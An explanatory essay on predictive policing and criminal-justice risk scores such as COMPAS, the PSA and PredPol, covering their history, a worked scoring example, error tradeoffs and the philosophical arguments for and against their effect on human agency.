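# Predictive Policing and Risk Scores in Criminal Justice: What They Do to Human Agency

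## How risk scores and crime forecasts work, and whose agency is at stake

Predictive policing uses statistics to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. Courts, probation services and parole boards use a related tool, the risk score, which is a number or band (low, medium, high) estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, be rearrested or miss court. Officials made such estimates in their heads long before there were formulas for them. Much of the decades-long debate over what the formulas change concerns human agency, the power to form a judgement and act on it.

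Statistical prediction entered criminal justice through parole. Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003) traces how American states gave parole boards wide discretion over release as they adopted indeterminate sentences in the twentieth century. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He scored each parolee on 21 recorded facts, giving one point for each fact associated with a below-average rate of failure. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* counts the Illinois scale as the first actuarial tool in criminal justice, meaning one that bases its predictions on the outcomes of past cases. Most of the early models included race as a factor. Stevenson and Cox's *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* links the method's origins to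 eugenics but adds that these origins do not automatically condemn its use today. The US Parole Commission later adopted its own points scale, the Salient Factor Score. In 1998 the company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), now the most disputed of these tools. PredPol, a product that forecasts where to patrol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California around 2010. In 2013 the Arnold philanthropy produced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for decisions before trial.

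### Where predictions enter

Patrol forecasts predict where crime is likely to happen. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to mark boxes roughly 500 feet across where property crime looked likely, though its record in independent tests was weak. Risk terrain modelling uses features of the surroundings, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can mark a location before anyone has reported a crime there. With either method, someone still has to decide what officers do when they arrive.

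Police have also used predictions about named people. From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police department scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be a "party to violence", as shooter or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough to interest the police. In Pasco County, Florida, an algorithm flagged likely future offenders, some of them minors, and sheriff's deputies then repeatedly visited their homes.

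A judge deciding on pretrial release may see a score from the PSA, which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide. At sentencing, a risk score usually appears in the presentence report that probation staff prepare. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers this use and defines "evidence based sentencing" to include assessing risk as part of the sentencing decision. Probation agencies sort their caseloads by score so that officers spend more time on people in higher risk bands. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) found that a majority of US paroling authorities had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools.

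Stand-alone patrol forecasts have since become less common in the United States, where vendors now build prediction into larger surveillance and data products. In September 2026, Tim Cushing, citing 404 Media, wrote on the *Predictive policing* page of the technology blog Techdirt that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025) summarises research by the civil liberties group Statewatch, which found that a growing number of police forces in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain were adopting predictive tools.

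### Building a score, step by step

The builder of a risk score first chooses an outcome to predict. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) chose three: failure to appear in court, a new arrest while on release, and a new arrest for a violent offence. They then searched about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions for the recorded facts that best predicted each outcome, and settled on nine, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool.

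Each fact then needs a weight. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much a fact raises the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The designers seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could add them easily. The last step is to divide the range of possible totals into bands.

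APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the full points tables, so anyone can calculate a score. In an invented example, police arrest Lewis, who is 22, for stealing a car. He is on release awaiting trial for an earlier theft, has one misdemeanour conviction, and missed one court hearing last year. He has never received a jail or prison sentence.

| Factor | Lewis | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
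|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current charge violent and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
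| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Score out of 6** | | **4** | **5** | **2 (no violence flag)** |

Small differences in the facts change the result. If the police had arrested Lewis after his 23rd birthday, he would have had two fewer points and a new-arrest score of 4 instead of 5. The pending charge, an accusation no court has ruled on yet, adds the most points. Without it, his new-arrest score would be 3. If the current charge were assault, he would have four points in the last column, and the report to the judge would include a violence flag.

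Suppose Lewis missed his hearing because he was in hospital. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only administrative records, not what the defendant reports about himself. It specifies that an absence for this reason still counts, though staff can mention the explanation to the judge. Leaving out the missed hearing would have lowered Lewis's first two scores to 3 and 4.

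A score of 5 has no set consequence, because the PSA recommends neither release nor detention. Each jurisdiction draws up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release, from no conditions to frequent check-ins or electronic monitoring. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the contents of every box to a local policy team. With the same scores, Lewis might therefore have to phone in once a month in one county and wear an ankle monitor in the next. The guide also acknowledges that a jurisdiction starting out does not know the local success rate for each score, so its first grid is based partly on results from elsewhere. The grid does not cover detention, because the law governs who is eligible for it.

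COMPAS follows the same steps with many more inputs, and its maker keeps the weights secret. Staff complete a questionnaire that yields 137 variables by the count of Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Some concern criminal history. Others are nearer to measures of poverty, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software groups the answers into subscales and combines some of these into risk scores. Northpointe (now Equivant) gives the form of the violence score in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), where each w stands for an unpublished weight:

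score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

The software then ranks the raw score against a norm group of other offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Deciles 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 4 means that about 30 per cent of the norm group scored lower and 60 per cent higher, not that the person has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. Because each agency picks its own norm group, such as prisoners or people on probation, the same answers can put a person in different bands at different agencies.

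Age strongly affects risk scores. Northpointe describes a hypothetical man with five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, who is in the top decile for history of violence but scores only 3 for violent risk, largely because he is 51 and was 33 at his first arrest. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8. Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the age effect from scores in Broward County, Florida, and found evidence against the linear relationship that Northpointe's formula implies. Only the company can confirm the actual relationship, but the researchers conjecture that the raw general score falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

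RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) stresses that the label "artificial intelligence" covers a wide range of methods, and none of the tools described so far uses advanced machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use rest on older, simpler actuarial statistics. They could identify only one machine-learning system in actual use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It uses a random forest, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. They suggest that the opacity of machine-learning models may help explain why such systems are rare. The evidence that these models predict crime better is also mixed, possibly because risk tools usually use only a handful of simple predictors, which leaves little for complex methods to find. When a score is opaque, the cause is therefore more often a trade secret than mathematical complexity. A judge could check Lewis's PSA score by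 hand, and could probably do the same for COMPAS if Northpointe released the weights and scoring rules.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for crime

The outcome a tool predicts deserves at least as much scrutiny as its arithmetic. Tools can't learn from unrecorded offences, so their builders use recorded events such as arrests or convictions instead. The PSA's "new criminal arrest" covers any arrest or citation during release for an offence that could carry jail time, even if no conviction follows. COMPAS's general scale originally predicted a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years, and later studies tested it against arrests in some places and convictions in others.

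Arrest is a flawed substitute for offending because police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders. Imagine two neighbourhoods where people use drugs at the same rate, but one has twice as many police patrols. Police will arrest more people there, and a tool fitted to those arrests will rate its residents as riskier. The tool will be right that they are more likely to be rearrested but wrong that they commit more crime, and the arrest data can't show the difference. Convictions are a stricter test that includes fewer innocent people, but they miss even more of the crime.

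Missed hearings have a similar problem, because the tool cannot distinguish people who fled from people who never received the summons. Under APPR's scoring rules, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear even when no record confirms that the summons reached the person. If a court schedules two of a defendant's cases for the same morning and he doesn't come, he has two failures, which add four points to his failure-to-appear score instead of two.

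Patrol forecasts pose a further difficulty because they can create a feedback loop, in which a forecast sends police to a place and what they record there strengthens the next forecast.

### Errors and thresholds

Every such tool makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a person flagged as risky who would not have offended, and a false negative is a person rated safe who does offend. The number of each depends partly on how well the tool predicts and partly on the threshold, the score above which officials treat someone as risky.

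Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 will reoffend. With one threshold a tool flags 300 people; with a stricter one it flags 150.

| | 300 flagged | 150 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 120 | 75 |
| Flagged, but would not (false positives) | 180 | 75 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend (false negatives) | 80 | 125 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 620 | 725 |

At the looser threshold, three in five of the people flagged would not have offended, compared with half at the stricter one. The stricter threshold wrongly flags 105 fewer people but misses 45 more who go on to offend.

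Whether that exchange is a good one depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag brings a text message about the next court date, 180 false positives do almost no harm. If it brings three months in jail, they do great harm, though the harm to the victims of the 45 extra offenders would count too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and the example supports them: more data might improve the tool, but somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. The looser threshold classifies 74 per cent of the 1,000 people correctly and the stricter one 80 per cent, but a tool that flagged nobody would also classify 80 per cent correctly.

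False negatives are also easier to see than false positives. When someone released by a judge commits a serious crime, it may well make the news. A person jailed because of a false positive cannot show that he would not have committed a crime, and the official who jailed him never learns of the mistake.

In the example, a judge deciding the case of one flagged person would know that 40 per cent of the 300 people flagged will reoffend, but not whether this person will. Northpointe likewise tells its users that its risk scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, not "a particular high-risk individual".

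### Whose agency is at stake

The official who decides, the person with the score and the public could each lose agency to these tools, in different ways.

For an official, agency means weighing the case and being able to act on the conclusion. Officials exercise it most plainly when they override the tool, which means departing from its recommendation. A judge overrides the grid, for example, by believing Lewis about the hospital and giving him a lower release level than it suggests. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, and encourages them to override it and record why. APPR insists that the decision always lies with the judge, but it also advises jurisdictions to limit the types of situation that justify an exception, because it fears that exceptions will become the norm. A court can follow both pieces of advice, but judges who have to justify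 overriding the tool and never have to justify agreeing with it may begin to override it less often.

Formal power is only part of agency, since an official can keep the right to override a score but stop using it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have led to a different decision. For example, a judge might read Lewis's hospital record, find it convincing, and still leave him at the higher level because the sheet shows a 5. Anchoring happens earlier, when the first number a person sees influences their later judgement. A judge who sees the 5 before hearing any argument may treat it as the starting point and adjust too little, while sincerely believing the assessment is independent.

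A count of overrides cannot by itself show whether officials still decide, because a judge who agrees with the score in 95 cases out of 100 may have thought hard about every one of them. Officials lose agency when they keep agreeing with the score even where the evidence in front of them points the other way, or when rules and workloads leave them no real chance to disagree. Here, meaningful human involvement means review by a person with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome.

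The person with the score has a different interest: he wants to be able to affect the prediction by what he does and to challenge it when it is wrong. Lewis can do little about his PSA score in the short run. He can keep out of trouble and attend his hearings, but finding a job or entering drug treatment will not lower it. COMPAS does count work and drug use, which gives people something they can change but also counts against those who cannot find a job. APPR wants the defendant and defence counsel to receive the scores. Police lists, however, have often been secret, and at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Andrea Headley noted that there is no legal mechanism for correcting errors in predictive policing or challenging its findings. Lewis loses agency if he cannot find out his score, correct a false entry, or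 put his side to anyone with the power to act on it. Without the PSA, though, he would face a judge's private impression of him, which he could not inspect either, and if a low score gets him released before trial, he has far more control over his life than he would in jail.

The public exercises its agency through choices made before any individual case: whether to use a tool at all, which outcome it should predict, where to set the thresholds and what follows from a high score. A community loses this power when a vendor or a closed committee makes those choices and nobody has to answer for the result. Chicago declined to disclose the variables behind its list, and in Los Angeles basic facts about the police programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. The PSA's points are public, but APPR's list of who usually fills in the grid includes judges, lawyers, police,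 and court, jail and victim-services staff, and no ordinary residents. At the same workshop, Andrew Ferguson argued that place-based prediction should have democratic approval, clear policies set in advance and audits that give the community a say.

These interests can conflict. Suppose an elected county board approves a grid under which Lewis would go home with monthly check-ins, but a judge who distrusts the grid sets cash bail that Lewis cannot pay. The judge is clearly exercising agency by overriding the grid, but the override also keeps Lewis in jail and sets aside a decision by the public's representatives. If the judge were bound by the grid, Lewis would go home and the board's decision would stand, but the judge would lose the power to decide otherwise.

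## The case that scoring people for future crime wrongs them

Suppose the PSA correctly forecasts that half of all defendants with Lewis's scores will be arrested again. On one view, a judge would still wrong Lewis by jailing him because of this forecast, whether it came from the PSA or the judge's own instinct, because what Lewis does next is up to him and no one should impose serious burdens on him by guessing at it. Better data would not answer this objection. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) sets aside racially biased error rates and faulty records as problems of using algorithms badly, and asks whether there is something wrong with using them at all.

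### Coercion should answer conduct

Criminal law mostly responds to wrongs that have already happened, and the presumption of innocence requires the state to prove a wrong before punishing anyone for it. Zedner's *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007) described a shift towards a "pre-crime society", which treats crime as a risk to be prevented. She sets out her objections in a later essay, *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, published by the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies.

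Zedner starts from the premise that the state may punish people only for wrongs they have committed. A forecast, however good, describes nothing the person has done, so punishing someone on a forecast treats them as guilty in advance. It also takes away what she, citing the philosopher Saul Smilansky, calls the "window of moral opportunity", the time in which they could still choose to do right. She recalls the story behind the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people whom three psychics have foreseen committing violence. Because the arrests prevent the crimes, nobody can show that the prisoners would have committed them.

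None of this depends on computers. Most of Zedner's examples are British statutes. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, for example, someone who buys a map or a railway timetable to prepare an act of terrorism can face life imprisonment.

One reply is that courts have long convicted people of attempted murder and conspiracy to murder, even when no one was killed. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Future threat* counts these crimes as major exceptions to criminal law's usual focus on past harm. But they require proof of what the defendant did and intended, which a risk score does not provide. Zedner would also require proof, even for attempts, that the person would have committed the full offence.

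Bail is a harder case for her side. Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that almost every decision in criminal justice already requires a prediction, whether about flight, reoffending or life after prison. If Lewis's judge has to ask whether he will come back to court, removing the PSA only changes how she answers. To be consistent, an opponent of pre-crime must also object to the judge's unaided forecast, and accept that some people whom everyone expects to offend will stay free until they do. That is hard to accept, but criminal courts already accept something like it whenever they acquit a defendant who is probably guilty.

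The argument has to change after a conviction, because the person has now committed a crime. Sabera's *Beyond "Fairness"* relies on negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. If a burglar deserves two years and a high score raises the sentence to three, the extra year is punishment for a burglary that hasn't happened, and a fairer algorithm would not fix that. The theory gives less reason to object when a low score cuts the sentence to one year, since it sets a maximum punishment but doesn't require anyone to serve all of it.

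### Judging a person as an individual

American courts often insist that the state treat people as individuals. Jorgensen's example is Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips. The court had a measured quantity from only one trip, and at sentencing it first multiplied that quantity by eight. After an appeal, prosecutors estimated the total using seizures from other smugglers who used the same method at the same airport. In 1997, Judge Newman rejected this estimate too, because the statistics concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

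The objection has an attractive premise, that people should answer only for their own behaviour. But if that meant courts had to ignore what other people did, they could hardly convict anyone, because all evidence relies on generalising from other cases. A jury trusts a fingerprint match because past matches have been reliable, and it doubts an eyewitness who saw a stranger at night because such witnesses often make mistakes.

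Using more detail does not solve the problem either. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson, 2020) compares a law that bans certain breeds of dog with one that requires a safety test for every dog. The testing law treats each dog as an individual only in the thin sense that it sorts dogs more finely. COMPAS, with its 137 variables, treats defendants as individuals in much the same sense.

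Eidelson argues that people are owed respect for their autonomy, meaning their capacity to make their own choices and build a life out of them. Officials must take seriously the choices that have shaped a person and remember that he will make more. They may still use statistics, as Eidelson had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). The later article is about race in American constitutional law, but the same test applies to risk scores. Suppose Lewis's lawyer offers evidence that Lewis has cut ties with the friends he used to steal with. A judge fails the test if she sees his score of 5 and refuses to look at the evidence, but she passes if she weighs both, even if she then detains him. Eidelson's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to using scores carelessly than to using them at all.

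Jorgensen goes further and understands the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. On her view, crimes by other young men with pending charges do not weaken Lewis's claim to be left alone, and a lower crime rate for everyone else does not make up for his month in jail.

Jorgensen also answers the objection that all evidence generalises. She says evidence differs in resilience, roughly how well a conclusion would stand up to further facts. Suppose a court knows only that 60 per cent of people with Lewis's record will be rearrested. If it learned that he had moved in with his grandmother and started a job, the figure might drop to 40 per cent. Clear video of him driving off in the stolen car would still show that he took it, whatever else the court learned about his life. Jorgensen argues that the more harm officials mean to do, the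 more resilient their evidence must be, and that statistics on their own never meet the standard. This rules out detaining someone on a score alone, but it is less clear that it rules out combining a score with a full hearing, where facts like Lewis's move and new job would come up.

### Treating people as able to choose otherwise

The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, argued in 1998 that to respect a man as a responsible citizen, the state must presume him harmless until his own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Duff grants that an observer might judge from the man's group that he is very likely to offend, but says the group is only the setting in which the man decides, by his own values, what to do.

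Duff objects to the state treating everyone in a high-risk group as though they had already chosen to offend. His objection doesn't depend on human behaviour being unpredictable. A forecast that 90 per cent of the group will offend could be correct while every member still makes a free choice.

Quarantine looks like a counterexample, since governments confine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and few people consider this an insult to their autonomy. A defender of Duff can answer that a virus spreads whether or not the carrier wants it to, whereas a theft happens only if somebody decides to steal. This explains why the cases differ, but people who agree about everything else may still disagree about whether the difference justifies allowing a serious assault that the police could have prevented.

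Jorgensen herself doubts that merely predicting someone's behaviour is disrespectful. People predict what their friends will do all the time. She thinks the disrespect lies in using the prediction as grounds for harming that person. She also points out that Duff's presumption doesn't protect people who have already been convicted, so it gives no grounds for objecting to risk scores at sentencing. Nor does it settle whether a petty offence like Lewis's single misdemeanour makes him presumptively dangerous for a year, for life or not at all. The presumption applies most clearly against police lists, which can lead officers to visit someone with no convictions.

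Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), offer a test that does apply to sentencing. They ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it, given how reliable it is, whether it depends on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake and how unevenly the burdens fall. A convicted man can accept that he deserves punishment and still reasonably object to extra years in prison based on facts he is not responsible for.

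Some uses of a forecast leave the choice with the person. If a high failure-to-appear score brings Lewis a text message or a lift to court, he can ignore the message or turn down the lift, and Duff's argument gives no reason to object. But the person must really be able to refuse. If the sheriff's deputies in Pasco County had called their repeated visits support, that would not have made the visits optional for residents.

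### Burdens that rest on facts a person cannot change

In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) notes that parental neglect, domestic violence, money troubles and the criminality of relatives can all raise a person's risk score. She warns that algorithms may therefore treat people as predestined to commit crime. Someone already harmed by his parents' neglect would also fare worse in court because of it.

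The legal scholar Barbara Underwood argued in 1979 that predictions threaten autonomy most when they use factors beyond a person's control. The law respects people partly by telling them how to stay out of trouble. People can avoid punishment for stealing cars by not stealing them, but they can do nothing to avoid extra detention based on being 22 or having had a violent father. Underwood was also wary of using some facts that people do control. The early parole scale in Illinois took account of marital status, and a man should not have to marry to improve his chances of release.

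Jorgensen sets three conditions for any predictor used in criminal law. People must be able to control it, they must be able to find out that officials use it, and any burdens they cannot avoid must bring them greater benefits. The PSA meets the second condition because its points are published. It does less well on the first. Lewis chose to commit his misdemeanour, but he did not choose his age, and a pending charge depends on the police and the prosecutor as well as on him. COMPAS fails both of these conditions because its weights are secret and it includes questions about job prospects.

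Jorgensen argues that police need worry about offenders gaming a published predictor only if it is easy to avoid and loosely connected to crime. If police announce that they watch for bulk purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, they discourage would-be bombers and give farmers a chance to explain themselves. Where the connection is loose, she thinks the state has little business attaching such burdens to the predictor.

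Excluding age would make risk scores much less accurate. Jorgensen cites research in which a crude predictor using only date of birth and number of past convictions outperformed COMPAS. Age is also less troubling than race in one respect, since everyone is young once and the burden partly evens out over a lifetime. But courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, and a score that counts it against Lewis does the opposite. Jorgensen concedes that a tool restricted to acceptable factors might predict too poorly to justify its use.

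Judges who don't use a score can also hold youth, unemployment or a bad address against a defendant. Jorgensen objects to that as well, and she condemns cash bail on the same grounds. Bail is typically about $10,000, while people jailed because they can't post bond have a median income of $15,109 a year.

### How targeting the riskier group can raise crime

Harcourt, who traced the history of parole prediction, makes a separate argument in *Against Prediction* (2007) that does not depend on a claim about respect. When police concentrate on a group with a high offending rate to prevent more crime, the result depends on elasticity, meaning how much each group changes its behaviour when policing changes. If the targeted group barely responds, while everyone else notices that the police have turned away and offends more, total crime goes up.

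Imagine two groups, A and B, of 10,000 drivers each, some of whom carry drugs. Police can make 2,000 random searches, and they move 500 of those searches from group B to group A.

| | Searches | Drivers carrying drugs | Drivers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal searches** | | | |
| Group A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,500 | 150 |
| **Group A targeted** | | | |
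| Group A | 1,500 | 900 | 135 |
| Group B | 500 | 700 | 35 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,600 | 170 |

The police catch 20 more people and would probably see the change as a success, although 100 more people now carry drugs. The forecast was right, since group A had the higher rate both before and after the change.

The policy would have worked if the number carrying drugs had fallen to 700 in group A and risen only to 600 in group B, because the total would then have dropped to 1,300. So Harcourt's argument shows that targeting can backfire, but finding out whether it does requires measuring both groups' responses. Jorgensen gives one reason to worry about street crime in particular, which is that policing may do little to change its social causes. Because Harcourt's argument is about deterrence, it is a stronger objection to targeted stops and searches than to detention. A person in jail cannot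 steal cars on the street, however little his group responds to the police.

### *Against Predictive Optimization*

Zedner and Duff would object even to a perfect tool. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue mainly that actual tools do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers COMPAS but not place-based forecasts like PredPol.

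The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and a tool that screens families for child maltreatment. They looked for seven flaws in each. For COMPAS, they report concrete evidence of six and partial evidence of the seventh, that people can game the tool. The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and a defendant can easily guess which answer is safer.

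Several of the flaws concern accuracy. The tools predict arrest, although officials care about crime. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, and a tool built on one population may predict poorly for another. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the cases used to build the tool, so thresholds based on those cases lead to too much detention. When two groups have different rates of rearrest, no adjustment can make the algorithm fair to both by every measure. To offer a proper right of appeal, courts would have to explain the model, show defendants their data and review mistakes, which would take much of the labour the tool was meant to save.

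One of Wang and colleagues' objections would hold even if predictions were perfectly accurate. A decision can change the outcome being predicted, so the prediction alone is not enough to decide what to do. A higher bail amount, for example, can itself make reoffending more likely. And a correct forecast that Lewis will miss his hearing does not show whether jail, a reminder or a lift to court would do most to prevent it. Supporters of prediction had compared some policy choices to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for which a forecast of rain is enough because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem of this kind.

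Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. They set the strictest standard for systems like those used before trial, where the state imposes a severe burden and the defendant cannot go elsewhere. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they state the thesis more modestly, as a set of concerns that cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

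A tool can fall short of its advertising and still do better than a judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their survey of flaws does not make that comparison. A judge's hunch about Lewis may rest on the same arrest record and so share at least one of the flaws. They suggest alternatives such as helping defendants get to court and replacing complex models with simple ones that people can inspect. The PSA is already close to a simple model, so the complaint about contesting scores applies less to it than to COMPAS, but the complaint about fitting local conditions applies no less.

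### What the view condemns and what it permits

All of these arguments imply that it is wrong to arrest people who have committed no proven crime, or to send deputies to their homes again and again, because a list ranks them as dangerous. The European Union's ban on predicting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits reflects a similar concern. Most of the arguments also imply that it is wrong to detain a defendant before trial because of a score. Eidelson's argument implies this only if the judge lets the score replace consideration of what Lewis has made of himself.

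Sabera's argument implies that it is wrong to lengthen a sentence because of predicted crimes. Critics of risk scoring disagree more about parole, because a prisoner who is denied release may still be serving only the sentence he deserves. Jorgensen's conditions would still rule out denying parole because of facts outside the prisoner's control. This is a reason to object to rules like Louisiana's, which let only prisoners with a low computed risk seek parole.

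A court might try to avoid the problem by using scores only to release people who score low. Jorgensen accepts that this could be an improvement but worries that it would favour defendants without the markers of poverty. She suggests that once only marginalised people were left in jail, voters might lose interest in further reform, and the partial fix could be worse than none. She offers no evidence for this guess about politics, and people released in the meantime would have a strong reason to disagree with her.

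The view permits both forecasts that impose nothing on anyone, such as an estimate of how many probation officers a county will need, and offers of help that people can decline. It also permits some patrol forecasts. An officer may patrol an area because burglaries are predicted there, but the prediction gives her no grounds to stop Lewis for living there.

Jorgensen's most surprising exception is white-collar crime. She considers fraud and wage theft more predictable than street crime, with more victims per offence, and thinks extra scrutiny does little more than inconvenience the well-resourced people who usually commit them. She would even tolerate some secrecy about the predictors. But Duff's presumption of harmlessness applies to bankers as much as to car thieves, so her exception is easier to defend for auditing a bank's accounts than for the longer sentences she also mentions.

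## The case for giving statistical predictions more weight

A bail judge has to make a forecast with or without the PSA, so supporters of statistical tools compare the tool's forecast with hers and argue that hers is usually harder to defend. They generally don't want to remove the judge. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), for example, favours having judges follow the city's release tool by default and depart from it when a case has unusual features.

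### Twenty-one private rules

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), Ludwig and Mullainathan, economists who helped build New York's tool, collect evidence that a defendant's fate depends partly on luck. The most lenient fifth of New York judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A formula avoids this kind of variation because it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

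Defenders of discretion reply that judges differ because cases differ. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money first. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a sequence of at most five yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of decisions. That figure somewhat overstates how predictable the magistrates were, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18 per cent of the total.

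The magistrates followed different rules. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of two magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94 per cent of cases, so a 22-year-old like Lewis might walk out or need money for a bond depending on who was sitting that day. In similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Details missing from the records must explain some of that disagreement, but they should lower both figures, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the choice of magistrate.

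People defend discretion because it lets judges respond to the individual defendant. If magistrates mostly apply their own short rules, defendants would lose less individual attention than it seems when one published rule replaces those 21 private ones. Manchanda and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They take no position on whether rules are better than discretion, and they reject replacing judges with algorithms.

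Consistency alone is not a reason to prefer statistical predictions, because a simple rule can be as consistent as any algorithm. Under a 2019 court settlement, for example, Harris County automatically releases most people charged with misdemeanours, without a hearing or a risk score. The case for prediction also needs evidence that judges weigh the facts badly.

### The pull of the current charge

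The legal scholar Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, identifies an error he calls Current Offense Bias. Judges treat risky defendants as safe when the current charge is minor, and safe defendants as risky when it is serious. He considers it closely related to availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 2023 lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, Sunstein adds "Mugshot Bias". Judges are more likely to release defendants who look well groomed in their mugshots, even after researchers control for race, skin colour and demographics.

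In New York City, the charge can greatly affect whether judges follow a statistical tool's recommendation. Under state law, judges must base release on what will reasonably assure a return to court, and may not detain people for being dangerous. From 2021 to 2023, the city's tool recommended release without conditions for 79 per cent of people charged with violent felonies. When the tool made that recommendation, judges followed it in 30 per cent of violent felony cases, compared with 83 per cent of misdemeanour cases. They set bail or ordered detention in 41 per cent of those violent felony cases. Yet Goh and colleagues cite research showing that a violent felony charge does not make people less likely to return. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92 per cent attended every hearing.

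Judges also seem to count some facts twice. The tool had already deducted points for old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, but judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release defendants who had lost points for these reasons. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail for 44 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants. After the researchers controlled for charges, criminal history and other factors, the 15-point gap shrank to 6 points.

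The argument from liberty is that many people now in jail would have come back to court if released. Sunstein's estimate of the possible gain comes from a simulation on New York bail records, in which an algorithm jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The attendance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only people whom judges released, and judges may have held those who would have disappeared. Judges may also have been worried about danger, since the statute has required them since 2022 to consider whether the alleged offence involved "serious harm". If so, they were assessing danger rather than predicting attendance badly. The tool predicts only attendance, and the law arguably does not let judges decide on the basis of danger.

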